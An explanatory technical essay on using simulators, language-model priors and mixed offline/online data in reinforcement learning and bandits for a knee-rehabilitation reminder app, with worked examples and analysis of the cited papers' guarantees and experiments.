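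Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in such problems, direct transfer with random deviations can stall at a loss proportional to the simulator's error unless it uses a number of real episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. They instead use the simulator to learn how to explore. They train a set of policies that together reach as many different simulated situations as possible, then run these in reality, switching to random actions at various points. They fit a new policy to the resulting data, try both it and the simulator's original policy in reality, and keep the better one.

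In the lock example, one of the exploratory policies would take the first action every time, since that leads to a new state. The real system behaves like the simulated one until the last steps, so the policy reaches the state where they differ. Exploration can therefore still work when errors in the simulator make its solution fail, because reaching an informative state usually takes less precision than acting perfectly once there.

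The proof requires that:

- the simulator and reality have the same states, actions, rewards and starting point, and differ only in how likely each next state is;
- a limited number of features determine these probabilities (a *low-rank* structure), and the designers know the simulator's features;
- some policy can reach every part of the simulator's feature space;
- the class of value functions that the algorithm fits is rich enough to represent every update it has to make;
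- the simulator's error is below a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

The last condition is weaker than the one for direct transfer, because it doesn't get stricter as the team demands a better policy. But the proof still requires a very small error. For the lock, the error must be below 1/(8192 × H), which is about 0.00002 for five steps and less than one in a million for 140. The number of real episodes that the proof guarantees will be enough is proportional to the 16th power of the horizon and inversely proportional to the eighth power of the permitted loss, so halving the permitted loss multiplies the episodes by 256. As with SPIBB, the evidence for using the method in practice comes from experiments.

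In the main experiment, a real robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy for the task in simulation, along with 15 exploratory policies. Although they varied the friction of the simulated table, the task policy failed on the real one. Direct transfer, in which that policy continued learning on the real table, failed in all six runs, while learning with data from the exploratory policies succeeded in all six. Six runs per method is few, but if the methods were equally good, a split this complete would occur about once in 460 experiments. In two tests between different simulators, direct transfer never learned to touch a hanging ball and was slower than the exploratory method at hammering a nail.

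Exploratory policies can themselves harm people, whereas a puck isn't harmed by being pushed the wrong way a hundred times. Policies that aim to reach every possible situation would subject some people to a week of constant reminders and bring some to the point of deleting the app. The random actions afterwards are also necessary. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that without them, in some problems, a team can never identify the best policy from the data, however many episodes it runs. A team could restrict exploration to harmless situations, but the guarantee would then not cover any others.

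Part of the idea does carry over. The three simulators of the knee app disagreed only about a reminder that directly follows another. Sending reminders only in the mornings did best across them, but that policy never produces two in a row, so a team that releases it will never learn which simulator is right. Deliberately sending some second reminders could settle the question. To distinguish a 60% response rate from the 52% that the fading simulator predicts, the team needs about 600 second reminders, plus 600 isolated ones for comparison. Spread over 100 people, that is six second reminders each in 70 days. If the third simulator is right, about six people will delete the app as a result. The team can therefore use the simulators to choose what to test and to estimate roughly how much harm the test would do, and the exploration budget determines whether that harm is acceptable.

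### Letting real responses set the weight

The same problem can occur when decisions don't come in sequences. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) consider a choice between two actions in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*. In the warm-start examples, the first action has a loss of 0.50 and the second a loss of 0.55, but with real users the second has a loss of only 0.45. The algorithm picks the action with the lowest plausible loss, which is the estimated loss minus an allowance for scarce data. Normally this allowance ensures that the algorithm tries a neglected action again. But if the algorithm counts plentiful warm-start examples as real ones, the allowance is tiny and grows very slowly, so the algorithm keeps choosing the first action.

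Zhang and colleagues prove that the wait before the algorithm first tries the better action can grow exponentially as the gap between the sources shrinks. Halving the gap roughly squares the wait. The total regret is then larger than if the algorithm had ignored the examples. When the examples are correct, the same algorithm has no regret, so ignoring them would be wasteful.

Their method, ARROW-CB, doesn't require the team to know the bias. It tries several weights between 0 and 1 for the real data, with the remainder going to the warm-start examples. For each weight, it fits a policy to the combined data and scores that policy on the next real response before using the response for training. It then acts on the weight with the best score so far, except in a small share of decisions made at random. Because one of the weights is 1, which leaves out the warm-start examples, the guaranteed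 regret is close to that of a cold start even if those examples are badly wrong. The regret added by searching for the weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 524 public classification data sets. They treated each possible label as an action and revealed only whether the chosen label was right. They corrupted the warm-start labels in different ways, for example by replacing some with the most common label, as a lazy annotator might.

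- With correct warm-start examples, a policy that used only these and never explored did best.
- With a quarter of the labels wrong, ARROW-CB generally beat every alternative, including the cold start.
- With every label moved to the next action on the list, so that the examples were completely misleading, the cold start did best. ARROW-CB was slightly worse because it first had to discover that the examples were useless.

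No other method was among the best in all conditions. More random exploration reduced the damage from misleading examples, since it exposed the problem sooner. The two main settings made 1.25% and 10% of decisions at random, which would be about two and 14 of the 140 decisions for each person in the knee app. Protection against a bad simulator therefore also requires some exploration, which can mean worse decisions for participants even when the simulator turns out to be good. The tests used fixed labels and single decisions, so they can't show what happens when a poor start drives people away before the weights have adjusted.

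Some users may also get no benefit even when the average improves. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) starts recommendations for new users from a mixture of user types learned from an earlier group. The average early benefit was larger when the new users were more similar to the earlier group. When the two groups differed severely, the method lost its advantage for the users with the highest regret, who most needed a good start.

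### Priors from language models

A team without records, as when the options are new, can ask a language model what people are likely to do. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) notes that most new comments on a platform have little or no feedback, so the prior strongly affects which ones users see first. *LLM-PriorCB* uses a language model's estimates only for the prior and leaves the rest to ordinary online learning, on the grounds that a language model making the decisions itself doesn't provide calibrated uncertainty. The risk is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' example. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines such starts, and later work cites it for the finding that misaligned simulated preferences can make learning worse.

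Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, add the language model's guesses during learning. After each decision, the model predicts what the rejected actions would have achieved, and the algorithm records these predictions as *pseudo-observations* with a low weight, such as a tenth of a real one. In the gated version, the language model also predicts the result of the chosen action before it is known. The algorithm keeps a running average E of the squared errors and sets

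weight = 0.3 × exp(−10 × E)

so a model that predicts badly should lose influence. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, over 100 decisions in each of two tasks. Lower regret is better.

| Task and method | Regret |
|---|---|
| News articles, no language model | 32 |
| News articles, prompt about the reader's likely clicks | 26 |
| News articles, same prompt with gating | 33 |
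| News articles, generic prompt about rewards | 35 |
| Mushrooms, no language model | 265 |
| Mushrooms, generic prompt | 295 |
| Mushrooms, generic prompt with more context | 365 |

In the news task, the algorithm chose one of five articles for each reader. Asking the language model directly whether the reader would click reduced regret by 19%, while an abstract question about rewards increased it. In the other task, the algorithm decided whether to eat a mushroom, with a large penalty for poisonous ones, and every version of the question made the results worse. The language model was given only coded features such as "odor=foul", and its predictions for the same action jumped between the best and the worst outcome.

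Pershin and colleagues think the gate failed because it was too strict, but I doubt it. They report values of E between 0.05 and 0.08, which by their formula give a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the constant 0.1 in the version that worked. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between 26 and 33 may be luck.

The gate has a deeper problem when the simulator predicts people's behavior, because most of the squared error comes from chance, as in the test of overall accuracy. If someone exercises 60% of the time, the formula gives a weight of 0.027 to a prediction of exactly 60% and 0.025 to one that is ten points off. To detect bias, the gate would have to compare average predictions with average outcomes for each action.

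*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) asks the language model for quantities that people can interpret, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. It converts the answers into starting values for a standard model of choice and updates these values as the person makes choices. The paper tests the method on seven data sets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, using 100 people from each. Six record choices between hypothetical options in surveys, and the seventh, on London travel, records real trips.

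Before it had observed any choices, the method predicted choices more accurately than an uninformed prior on all seven data sets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. Some of the larger gains overstate the method's benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on two data sets. On London travel, the method was 61.9% accurate, compared with 21.6% for the uninformed prior and 25% for guessing. A model fitted to the choices of other Londoners reached 78.3%.

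Arcanjo and colleagues also measure the prior's value by how many people the team would have to survey to do equally well. The prior was worth between about 6 and 40 people on *log-loss*, which penalises confident mistakes. On accuracy, it was worth at most about six people, except on the beer data set, where it was worth about 65. Most of the value came from general knowledge about the task. Telling the language model about the individual's age, income and habits added little on most data sets.

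On a survey of car buyers in China, the language model's prior was worse than the uninformed prior in log-loss, although slightly better in accuracy. On three data sets, a single observed choice cancelled its advantage in accuracy. The language model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each quantity on a Swiss travel survey, they had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the algorithm learned as fast as with a fixed, broad prior. By the rule m = s²/b², a range 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times too much weight. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore take only the central estimates from the language model and set the spread themselves.

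When 25 or more people were surveyed, the survey's average was at least as good as the language model's on every data set. This suggests that a language-model prior is most useful for designing a pilot of about 30 people and adds little once the pilot is over. However, the data sets mostly covered hypothetical choices between products or journeys, and responses to reminders may be harder or easier to predict.

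### Choosing what to use the simulator for

A simulator too poor for one purpose may be good enough for another. The choice depends on whether it ranks real policies correctly, how large its errors are compared with the differences between actions, and whether those errors carry over to later decisions. Where the evidence falls between two rows of the table, the lower row is safer for the people involved, unless the simulator is used to rule out actions that could injure them.

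| Decision | When it is justified | Example in the knee app |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the policy directly | The simulator has ranked several real policies correctly; its errors are less than half the difference between the actions; effects are short-lived; a mistake would do no lasting harm | Choosing between two wordings of a reminder, when the simulator predicts a ten-point difference and was within two points in a pilot |
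| Warm-start, then learn | The ranking is mostly right, and the team knows the typical size of the errors; real responses keep arriving for every permitted action, within conservative limits | A simulator typically ten points off supplies a prior worth 25 observations, and the algorithm can reduce that weight if a cold start would predict better |
| Use it only to choose what to test | Plausible simulators disagree, or no records exist for the action; the disagreement affects the choice of policy; the test fits the exploration budget | Sending a few second reminders to find out whether their effect fades or makes people leave |
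| Discard it | It ranks real policies no better than chance, gets the direction of a known effect wrong, or predicts new people worse than an uninformed prior | The simulator predicts a ten-point benefit from reminders, and a randomised pilot finds none |

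## Mixing old and new data: the DAgger loop

A team that starts from a simulator and keeps learning soon has two sets of data: the records used to build the simulator and the responses of the people now using the app. The team can refit the human model to both. Whether that helps depends on the proportion of old to new data and on which policy collected the new data.

### A model that is wrong where the new policy goes

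Suppose the old knee app rarely sent reminders. Its records contain 1,000 isolated reminders, 600 of them followed by a session, and only five reminders that came directly after another, four of them followed by a session. The true rate for these second reminders is 52%, so four or more sessions out of five would occur by chance about one time in five. A model fitted to the records predicts a 60% rate for isolated reminders and 80% for second ones. Its average error over these 1,005 reminders is only 0.14 percentage points. But the best policy according to the model is to send a reminder on every occasion, so nearly every reminder would directly follow another, and for those the model's prediction is 28 points too high.

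This problem is called *distribution mismatch* because the new policy produces different situations and actions from those in the model's training data. Planning makes it worse because it favors the actions with the highest predictions, which tend to be overestimates, as in offline learning. Ross and Bagnell (2012) show in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a policy planned from records of an existing policy can be arbitrarily worse than the existing one. Ten times as many records would contain only about 50 cases of a second reminder. It is quicker to run the new policy for a while, add the results to the data and refit the model. If 52 of the next 100 second reminders lead to a session, the estimate falls from 80% to 53%.

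Running the new policy corrects the model's optimism but not its pessimism, because the policy avoids actions the model undervalues. Swamy and colleagues' robot car, for example, never merged and so never learned that drivers would brake for it. The loop therefore needs a second source of data that includes good actions the current model undervalues.

### Two algorithms with one name

The original DAgger learns to imitate an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) begins with a weakness of behaviour cloning. A copy that makes a mistake may land in a situation the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes, so the total can grow with the square of the number of steps. The paper cites an example with an exact formula, in which a program predicts a yes-or-no sequence. The program is wrong 1% of the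 time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous answer, it makes about 47 mistakes in 140 steps instead of 1.4.

DAgger lets the copy act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. It adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the copy on the whole set and repeats. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The gap in performance between the copy and the expert does too, as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. That condition fails if one wrong reminder can make a person delete the app.

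For the knee app, a physiotherapist would review each situation the app had brought about and say whether to send a reminder. The app would learn to imitate the physiotherapist, who would have to be available throughout.

The version by Ross and Bagnell matters more here. It refits a model of the environment, which for the app is the human model. No expert has to label the data, because the label is the person's response, such as whether they exercised after the app sent a reminder. The resulting policy can be better than the expert's. But an expert can label a situation without anyone receiving the suggested action, while a response exists only if someone has received the action.

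*Data as Demonstrator*, described in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), applies data aggregation to multi-step prediction. It trains the model to continue from its own earlier predictions, using the recorded sequence as the correct continuation. This can reduce the build-up of errors in a simulator without new trials on people.

### The loop line by line

Before starting, the team chooses an *exploration distribution*, a source of situations and actions that ideally includes what a good policy would do. It could be an expert's decisions, or current practice with some random variation. The team also needs a first human model, such as the simulator, and the best policy under that model. Each round then goes as follows.

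1. For each sample in the batch, toss a coin.
2. On heads, take a situation and an action from the exploration distribution and record the response.
3. On tails, run the current policy from the start. After each decision, stop with probability 1 − γ. Record only the last decision and the response to it.
4. Add the batch to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Refit the human model to the whole set.
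6. Compute the best policy according to the new model, and use it in the next round.

The random stopping in step 3 gives later decisions less weight, as the discount factor does. After the last round, the team can use the best policy in the sequence or pick one from the sequence at random for each person. The final policy usually does about as well, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### What the theory guarantees

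Ross and Bagnell compare the loop with a batch method that collects all its data from the exploration distribution, fits one model and plans once. They count costs instead of rewards, so in the knee app a missed session could cost 1 and a completed one 0. For any comparison policy, such as a physiotherapist's, they limit how much more the learned policy can cost:

batch: extra cost ≤ planning error + ½ × (c_learned + c_comparison) × H × model error

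loop: extra cost ≤ planning error + c_comparison × H × average model error

- The *planning error* is how much better the comparison policy is than the learned one according to the model. It is zero or less if the planner finds the model's best policy.
- The *mismatch factor* c compares a policy with the exploration distribution. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the policy produces a combination and how often the exploration distribution does. If some combination makes up 1% of the exploration data but half of the policy's decisions, c is at least 50.
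- *H* converts errors in single predictions into errors in total cost. It equals γ × (range of costs) ÷ (1 − γ)², so it grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the system looks, as in the simulation lemma.
- The *model error* adds up the differences between predicted and real probabilities over all possible responses, then averages over the data. In the loop it has two parts: the error of the best model in the class, and a regret term for not having found that model from the start. The regret term shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

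Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, costs are between 0 and 1, the model error is 0.001 and planning is perfect. Then H is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and the largest possible total cost is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the mismatch factor is 50 for the learned policy and 2 for the comparison policy.

batch: ½ × (50 + 2) × 90 × 0.001 = 2.34

loop: 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18

The loop's limit is 13 times lower because it doesn't include the learned policy's mismatch factor. Nobody can know that factor in advance, since it depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet.

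The comparison somewhat favors the loop because it uses an error of 0.001 for both methods, even though the errors are averaged over different data. The batch method's average covers only exploration data, while the loop's also includes data from every policy it has tried. This more varied mixture may be harder to fit. In this example, the loop's error could be up to 13 times the batch method's before the loop had the higher limit.

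An error of 0.001 is also unrealistically small. For a yes-or-no response, it means predicting the probability to within 0.05 percentage points. If predictions are off by two percentage points, the loop's limit is 7.2 out of 10, and the batch method's is 94, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum of 10. The formulas are more useful for deciding which data to collect than for predicting how well a policy will do on people.

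### Why half and half

In the proof, the model's estimate of the learned policy's total cost is off by at most H/2 times the model's error on that policy's data. Its estimate for the comparison policy is off by at most H/2 times its error on the comparison policy's data, and that error is at most c times its error on the exploration data. If half of the samples come from the learned policy and half from the exploration data, a low average error ensures that the error on each is low.

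With an uneven split, the model can be bad on the smaller part while its average stays good. The same argument gives these limits for the example:

| Share of samples from exploration | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9.00 |
| None | No limit |

For these numbers, a share of two-thirds would be slightly better, with a limit of 0.135. But the best share depends on the comparison policy's mismatch factor, which is usually unknown. An even split's limit is never more than twice the lowest possible one.

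The split matters most when no model in the class is right. If one model can fit all the data, even a few exploration samples will eventually identify it. Otherwise, the fitting procedure has to lose accuracy somewhere, and it will lose it on the smaller part of the data.

### When no model fits

"Agnostic" in Ross and Bagnell's title means that the guarantee holds even if no model in the class is correct. Either the loop finds a good policy, or no model in the class has a low error on the combined data. In the second case, the team needs a better class of models. With the batch method, the model can fit the exploration data almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy, so the team gets no such warning.

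Suppose the knee app's model assumes that every reminder has the same effect, but people exercise after 60% of isolated reminders and 52% of second ones. With equal numbers of both, the model predicts 56% for each and keeps recommending a reminder every time, however much data the team collects. That four-point error puts the loop's limit at 14.4, which is above the maximum possible value of 10, so the limit guarantees nothing.

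Checking each kind of reminder separately, as in the tests of a simulator, would reveal the problem, because with 600 reminders of each kind, the eight-point difference is nearly three times its standard error.

A low error may also be the wrong goal. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two candidate models. The model with the lower error leads to the worse policy, because its only mistake is at the decision that determines whether the agent ends up in a high-cost state. The other model is right only at that decision. Vemula and colleagues therefore judge a prediction by how much it changes the expected future cost, so mistakes that barely affect that cost count for little. They report gains on simulated benchmarks. In the knee app, a one-point error about who deletes the app would count for much more than a one-point error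 about who exercises tonight.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter. In one task it had to hover despite random disturbances, and in a harder one it had to fly circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They compared the loop with the batch method and with an earlier loop that used an expert's flights only in the first round. They ran each comparison 20 times and tried three exploration sources: points near the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with random changes to its commands.

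The DAgger loop learned to hover well with all three sources, while the batch method did so with only one. The same was true when the controls had a delay that no model in the class could represent. The loop eventually hovered better than the expert, which had not allowed for the disturbances or the delay. The earlier loop improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round.

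These results support the main claims, including the claim about models that don't fit. But the bad policies tried during learning harmed nobody. In the circling task, the first controller couldn't perform the manoeuvre at all. Learning to hover took 5,000 to 10,000 samples, and learning to circle took 50,000. Even if the knee app kept every decision as a sample, collecting 50,000 would require 357 people to stay for the full 70 days.

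### Running the loop on people

Collecting samples from people takes up their time, and step 3 wastes much of it if followed literally. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run lasts ten decisions on average and yields one sample, so 100 samples take about 1,000 decisions. A real team would keep every decision from each run, although decisions by one person resemble each other and so provide less information about people in general than the same number from different people.

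Nobody can place a person in a chosen situation, so the exploration half has to come from a policy. Ross and Bagnell suggest using the policy the team wants to improve, perhaps with some random actions added. For the knee app, half of the people in each round could receive the baseline with a few random changes while the other half receive the current policy. This is better for the people involved because each untested policy reaches only half of them, and the team can see at once if that half is doing worse than the baseline group.

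Being very cautious with the random changes protects people in the baseline group but weakens the guarantee for everyone who comes later. For example, if good policies send second reminders at 30% of decisions and the baseline group gets them at only 1%, the comparison policy's mismatch factor is at least 30 instead of 2, and the loop's limit is at least 15 times higher.

The early policies may be poor because they come from a model with little relevant data. The theory limits only the average extra cost over all rounds. If that average is 0.18 over 20 rounds, participants in one round could still bear an extra cost of 3.6 out of 10 while the other 19 rounds match the comparison policy. To help with this, the original DAgger can have the expert make all the decisions in the first round and a falling share afterwards, for example half in the second round and a quarter in the third. Ross and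 colleagues found that handing over completely after the first round often worked best, but they tested on video games and handwriting recognition. With people, I think a slower handover is worth some loss of speed.

Small batches also limit the damage. Suppose each second reminder has a 1% chance of making a person delete the app, and the first model doesn't capture this and recommends a reminder on every occasion. If the team gives this policy to 200 people for 70 days before refitting, about 150 of them will delete the app. If it gives the policy to 20 people for a week, two or three will, and there is a 93% chance of at least one deletion for the next model to learn from. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, but each refit uses all the earlier data too, so one odd week has less and less influence. Short rounds can't catch harm that takes longer than a round to appear. If people tire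 of the app only after a month, the team will have used four weekly policies before the data show it.

### Can stored records do the exploring?

Many teams already have thousands of records from their baseline. If they could use these for the exploration half, they would need new people only for the current policy, and the loop would require half as many new decisions.

Ross and Bagnell draw new exploration samples in every round and don't discuss reusing old records, so what follows is an inference from their proof. If the old records come from the same population, under a baseline whose random choices the team knows, then a record that the loop hasn't used yet has the same distribution as a fresh sample and can't have influenced the current policy. The team could therefore use each record once, in random order. Twenty rounds of 200 samples, half of them from old records, would need 2,000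 records, fewer than a trial the size of the first HeartSteps study could supply.

The inference fails if people have changed. Suppose people used to exercise after 60% of reminders and now do so after 50%. If half of the data always come from the old records, the model's estimate settles at 55%, however many new data the team collects. If the team instead pools 1,000 old records with all the new ones, the estimate is 55% after 1,000 new responses and 51% after 9,000. The even split ensures that the exploration data are not neglected, but it also preserves their errors.

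*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that if the team knows nothing about how the environment has changed, old data in general don't reduce the number of new samples it needs, even when the change is subtle. If the team knows how large the change may be, the paper's algorithm can beat learning from new data alone.

*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires a limit on the change for each situation and action. Its algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from new data alone and one from all the data with an allowance for the change, and uses the lower one. If the old data are misleading, the allowance is large, so the algorithm uses the first estimate.

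In the guarantee, the benefit of old data disappears quickly as the possible change in the probabilities grows. For a five-step task in which a wrong action loses half a point, the benefit is gone once that change reaches 0.004. As with the other bounds, the method may do better in practice than its guarantee.

A team that wants to use stored records should therefore keep a small fresh baseline group and compare the records with it. With 400 new decisions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point change but not a two-point one.

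### How later methods mix the data

Later researchers used stored records this way, mostly in simulated robots and games. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for an environment that doesn't change. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, fits the values Q(s, a) directly instead of fitting a model. It uses a fixed set of records plus everything its own policies have collected. If the values are accurate on both, the policy is at least as good as any policy the records cover well. If they are inaccurate on the policy's own data, the policy has reached unfamiliar situations, and the next refit includes data from them.

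Song and colleagues weight the records comparably to the new data, an idea they credit to Ross and Bagnell. Otherwise the records' share shrinks as new data arrive, and the algorithm can forget what it learned from them. With 100,000 stored steps, their algorithm Hy-Q learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard to explore, nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for such games. When half of the records were random play, Hy-Q could still use them, but behaviour cloning failed completely.

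Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, introduced RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which draws half of every training batch from old data and half from new. They liken this to Ross and Bagnell's scheme, although that scheme splits the data being collected rather than the examples used for training. In RLPD, the current policy collects all the new data. With 1,000 old records and 9,000 new ones, RLPD gives each old record nine times the weight of a new one.

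Even with equal sampling from old and new data, the value estimates could grow out of control on complex tasks, so Ball and colleagues added a normalisation step that keeps them bounded. With this and other changes, their method, RLPD, did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

There is still no agreed ratio of old to new data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for sampling at random, because some records are redundant and others are vital to the current policy, so it selects records actively. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples old and new data equally when it builds on RLPD, but elsewhere uses balanced replay, which samples old records more often if they resemble the new data.

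Some methods do not keep the old data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) first examines what happens when training switches from old data to new data alone. On a simulated kitchen task, two common methods fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. Cautious offline training had given low values to unfamiliar actions. When the policy tried these actions online, the updates spread the low values to other situations, and the policy got worse before the values recovered.

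Their remedy is to run the trained policy unchanged for the first 5,000 steps. The system then starts learning with these steps as its initial data and never uses the old records again. It learned faster and performed better in the end than the methods that kept the old records.

For the knee app, 5,000 decisions would cover the full stays of about 36 people. One advantage of such a warm-up with people is that the team can watch a fixed policy before it begins to change. Discarding the old records afterwards is also attractive if the population has changed. However, the benchmarks measure success at a task, and a record may also be valuable as evidence of harm. If the old data contain the only evidence that an action once injured somebody, the team should permanently prohibit that action before discarding the data.

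These results conflict less than they seem to. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between preserving what a system learned from old data and adapting to new data. It argues that different situations call for different designs. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards adapting. Because stored demonstrations are often too uniform or too poor, its system learns which actions to imitate from its own recent experience. The system did well on simulated control tasks, but if it were used with people, the first participants would not have the protection of demonstrations.

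### Demonstrations first, then preferences

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces BRIDGE, an algorithm that combines old and new data when no sensor can measure success. BRIDGE first uses an expert's demonstrations to fit a copy of the expert's policy and a model of the environment. It then builds a set of policies around the copy that should contain the expert's true policy with high probability, and online learning may only use policies in this set. In each round, the algorithm picks two of them that differ where its estimates are still uncertain, and an expert says which of the two resulting sequences is better.

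More demonstrations tighten the boundary and leave less to learn online. With n demonstrations and T online rounds, and leaving out constants and some logarithms, the regret is at most

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T ÷ √(n × v)

where v is the probability of the rarest situation and action that the expert's policy produces. With 100 rounds and v = 0.01, this is about 18 for 100 demonstrations and 2 for 10,000. With unlimited demonstrations it falls to zero.

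BRIDGE also pools old and new counts in its model of the environment, so old data lose influence as new data arrive. In two small artificial worlds and two simulated robot tasks, it had lower regret than either copying the expert or learning from preferences alone.

Keeping exploration close to an expert's behaviour is appealing when people are involved, but the guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the demonstrations come from the best policy and not just a competent one. Reaching zero regret in the limit is therefore less impressive, because simply copying unlimited demonstrations from the best policy would do just as well. In the experiments, worse demonstrations shrank the boundary less, and a boundary that was too tight could exclude the best policy.

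The formula for the boundary also needs a lot of data. With the knee app's eight states, two actions and 140 decisions, the boundary wouldn't exclude any policy until the team had roughly a million demonstrated 70-day stays. A team with a few hundred would have to set a tighter boundary by judgement, and the proof would no longer cover that boundary.

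## Learning online within limits

BRIDGE keeps online learning close to an expert's policy. A team can also directly limit how often the app takes each action and how far people's results may fall below the baseline.

### How much to randomise

*Thompson sampling* takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. In the earlier example, a person exercised on six of ten occasions with a reminder and five of ten without. For each action, the app keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates. Before each decision, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and takes the action with the higher rate. If the app initially treated all rates as equally likely, it would send a reminder about two times in three. If the person had exercised on 60 of 100 occasions with a reminder and 50 of 100 without, it would send one 92% of the time.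 With three times as much data in the same proportions, it would send one 99% of the time.

Exploration therefore fades as the evidence grows. This is good for the person, but the records soon contain few cases of the other action, so designers often *clip* the probabilities, keeping them within set limits. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) uses limits of 10% and 90% in its simulations. With those limits, the app would send the reminder 90% of the time instead of 99%.

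The table shows what is lost by doing this if reminders raise the chance of exercising from 50% to 60%. The standard errors are for 30 people with 140 decisions each.

| Share of reminders withheld | Sessions lost per person | Standard error of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.6 points |
| 1% | 0.14 | 7.8 points |

Withholding 10% instead of 1% makes the estimate three times as precise, but each person loses just over one session in 70 days. Most of the benefit goes to later users rather than to the participants who lose sessions.

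Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, show how to calculate the limits from the precision a study needs. For a single constant effect, their formula requires the probability π of sending a reminder to satisfy

π × (1 − π) ≥ 7.85 × s² ÷ (people × decisions per person × effect²)

where s² is the noise variance and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 30 people and a ten-point effect, the limits are about 5% and 95%. With ten people they narrow to 17% and 83%. To detect a five-point effect with 30 people, they must be 25% and 75%. A small study of a weak effect therefore leaves little room for personalisation.

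*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to messages that lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a rest. In a simulated study with 15 people, 90 decisions and three actions, the paper's algorithms missed the target of 90% power without clipping. With clipping they reached it and still had lower regret than choosing at random throughout. Li and colleagues say that the loss from clipping vanishes as a study gains participants or becomes longer, but their formula supports only the claim about length, because one of its terms depends on how slowly the habituation wears off and not on the number of people. If 90% of the habituation carries over from one decision to the next, that term alone requires every action in a 90-decision study to have a probability of at least 21%.

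Clipping isn't always necessary. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) proposes a test that uses the probabilities Thompson sampling gives to each action, and its power doesn't depend on clipping. This test may be enough for a team that only wants to know whether one action is better, but evaluating other policies from the same records still requires both actions to keep appearing in them.

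### How often to update and whose data to use

Every update is in effect a new release. If the app makes two decisions a day for each of 100 people and updates weekly, a faulty policy makes 1,400 decisions before the next update. Daily updates would reduce this to 200 but leave staff less time to check each policy. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the example of a numerical overflow that produces an incorrect policy. A simple precaution is to keep the previous policy and return to it if the new one fails a check, for example because the number of reminders has suddenly doubled. Slow updates harm Thompson sampling less than a greedy algorithm, because Thompson sampling keeps collecting data on both actions between updates.

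The app also needs a plan for missing data and software failures. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that these problems can spread rapidly and silently. The baseline policy is the natural fallback, although *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes how the Oralytics app could use a coin toss instead.

Pooling people's data speeds up learning but introduces bias where people differ. Yao and colleagues run their algorithm separately for each person, partly because people join a study at different times. *IntelligentPooling* (2020) adjusts how much it personalises based on estimates of how much a message's effect varies between people and within each person. In simulations, its regret was 26% lower than that of the best existing approach.

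In a simplified calculation, such partial pooling gives a person's own data more weight when true effects vary more between people. After 140 decisions split evenly between the two actions, the estimate of one person's effect has a variance of 70 squared percentage points. If true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), the person's own data should get a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 70), or 26%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the weight is 76%.

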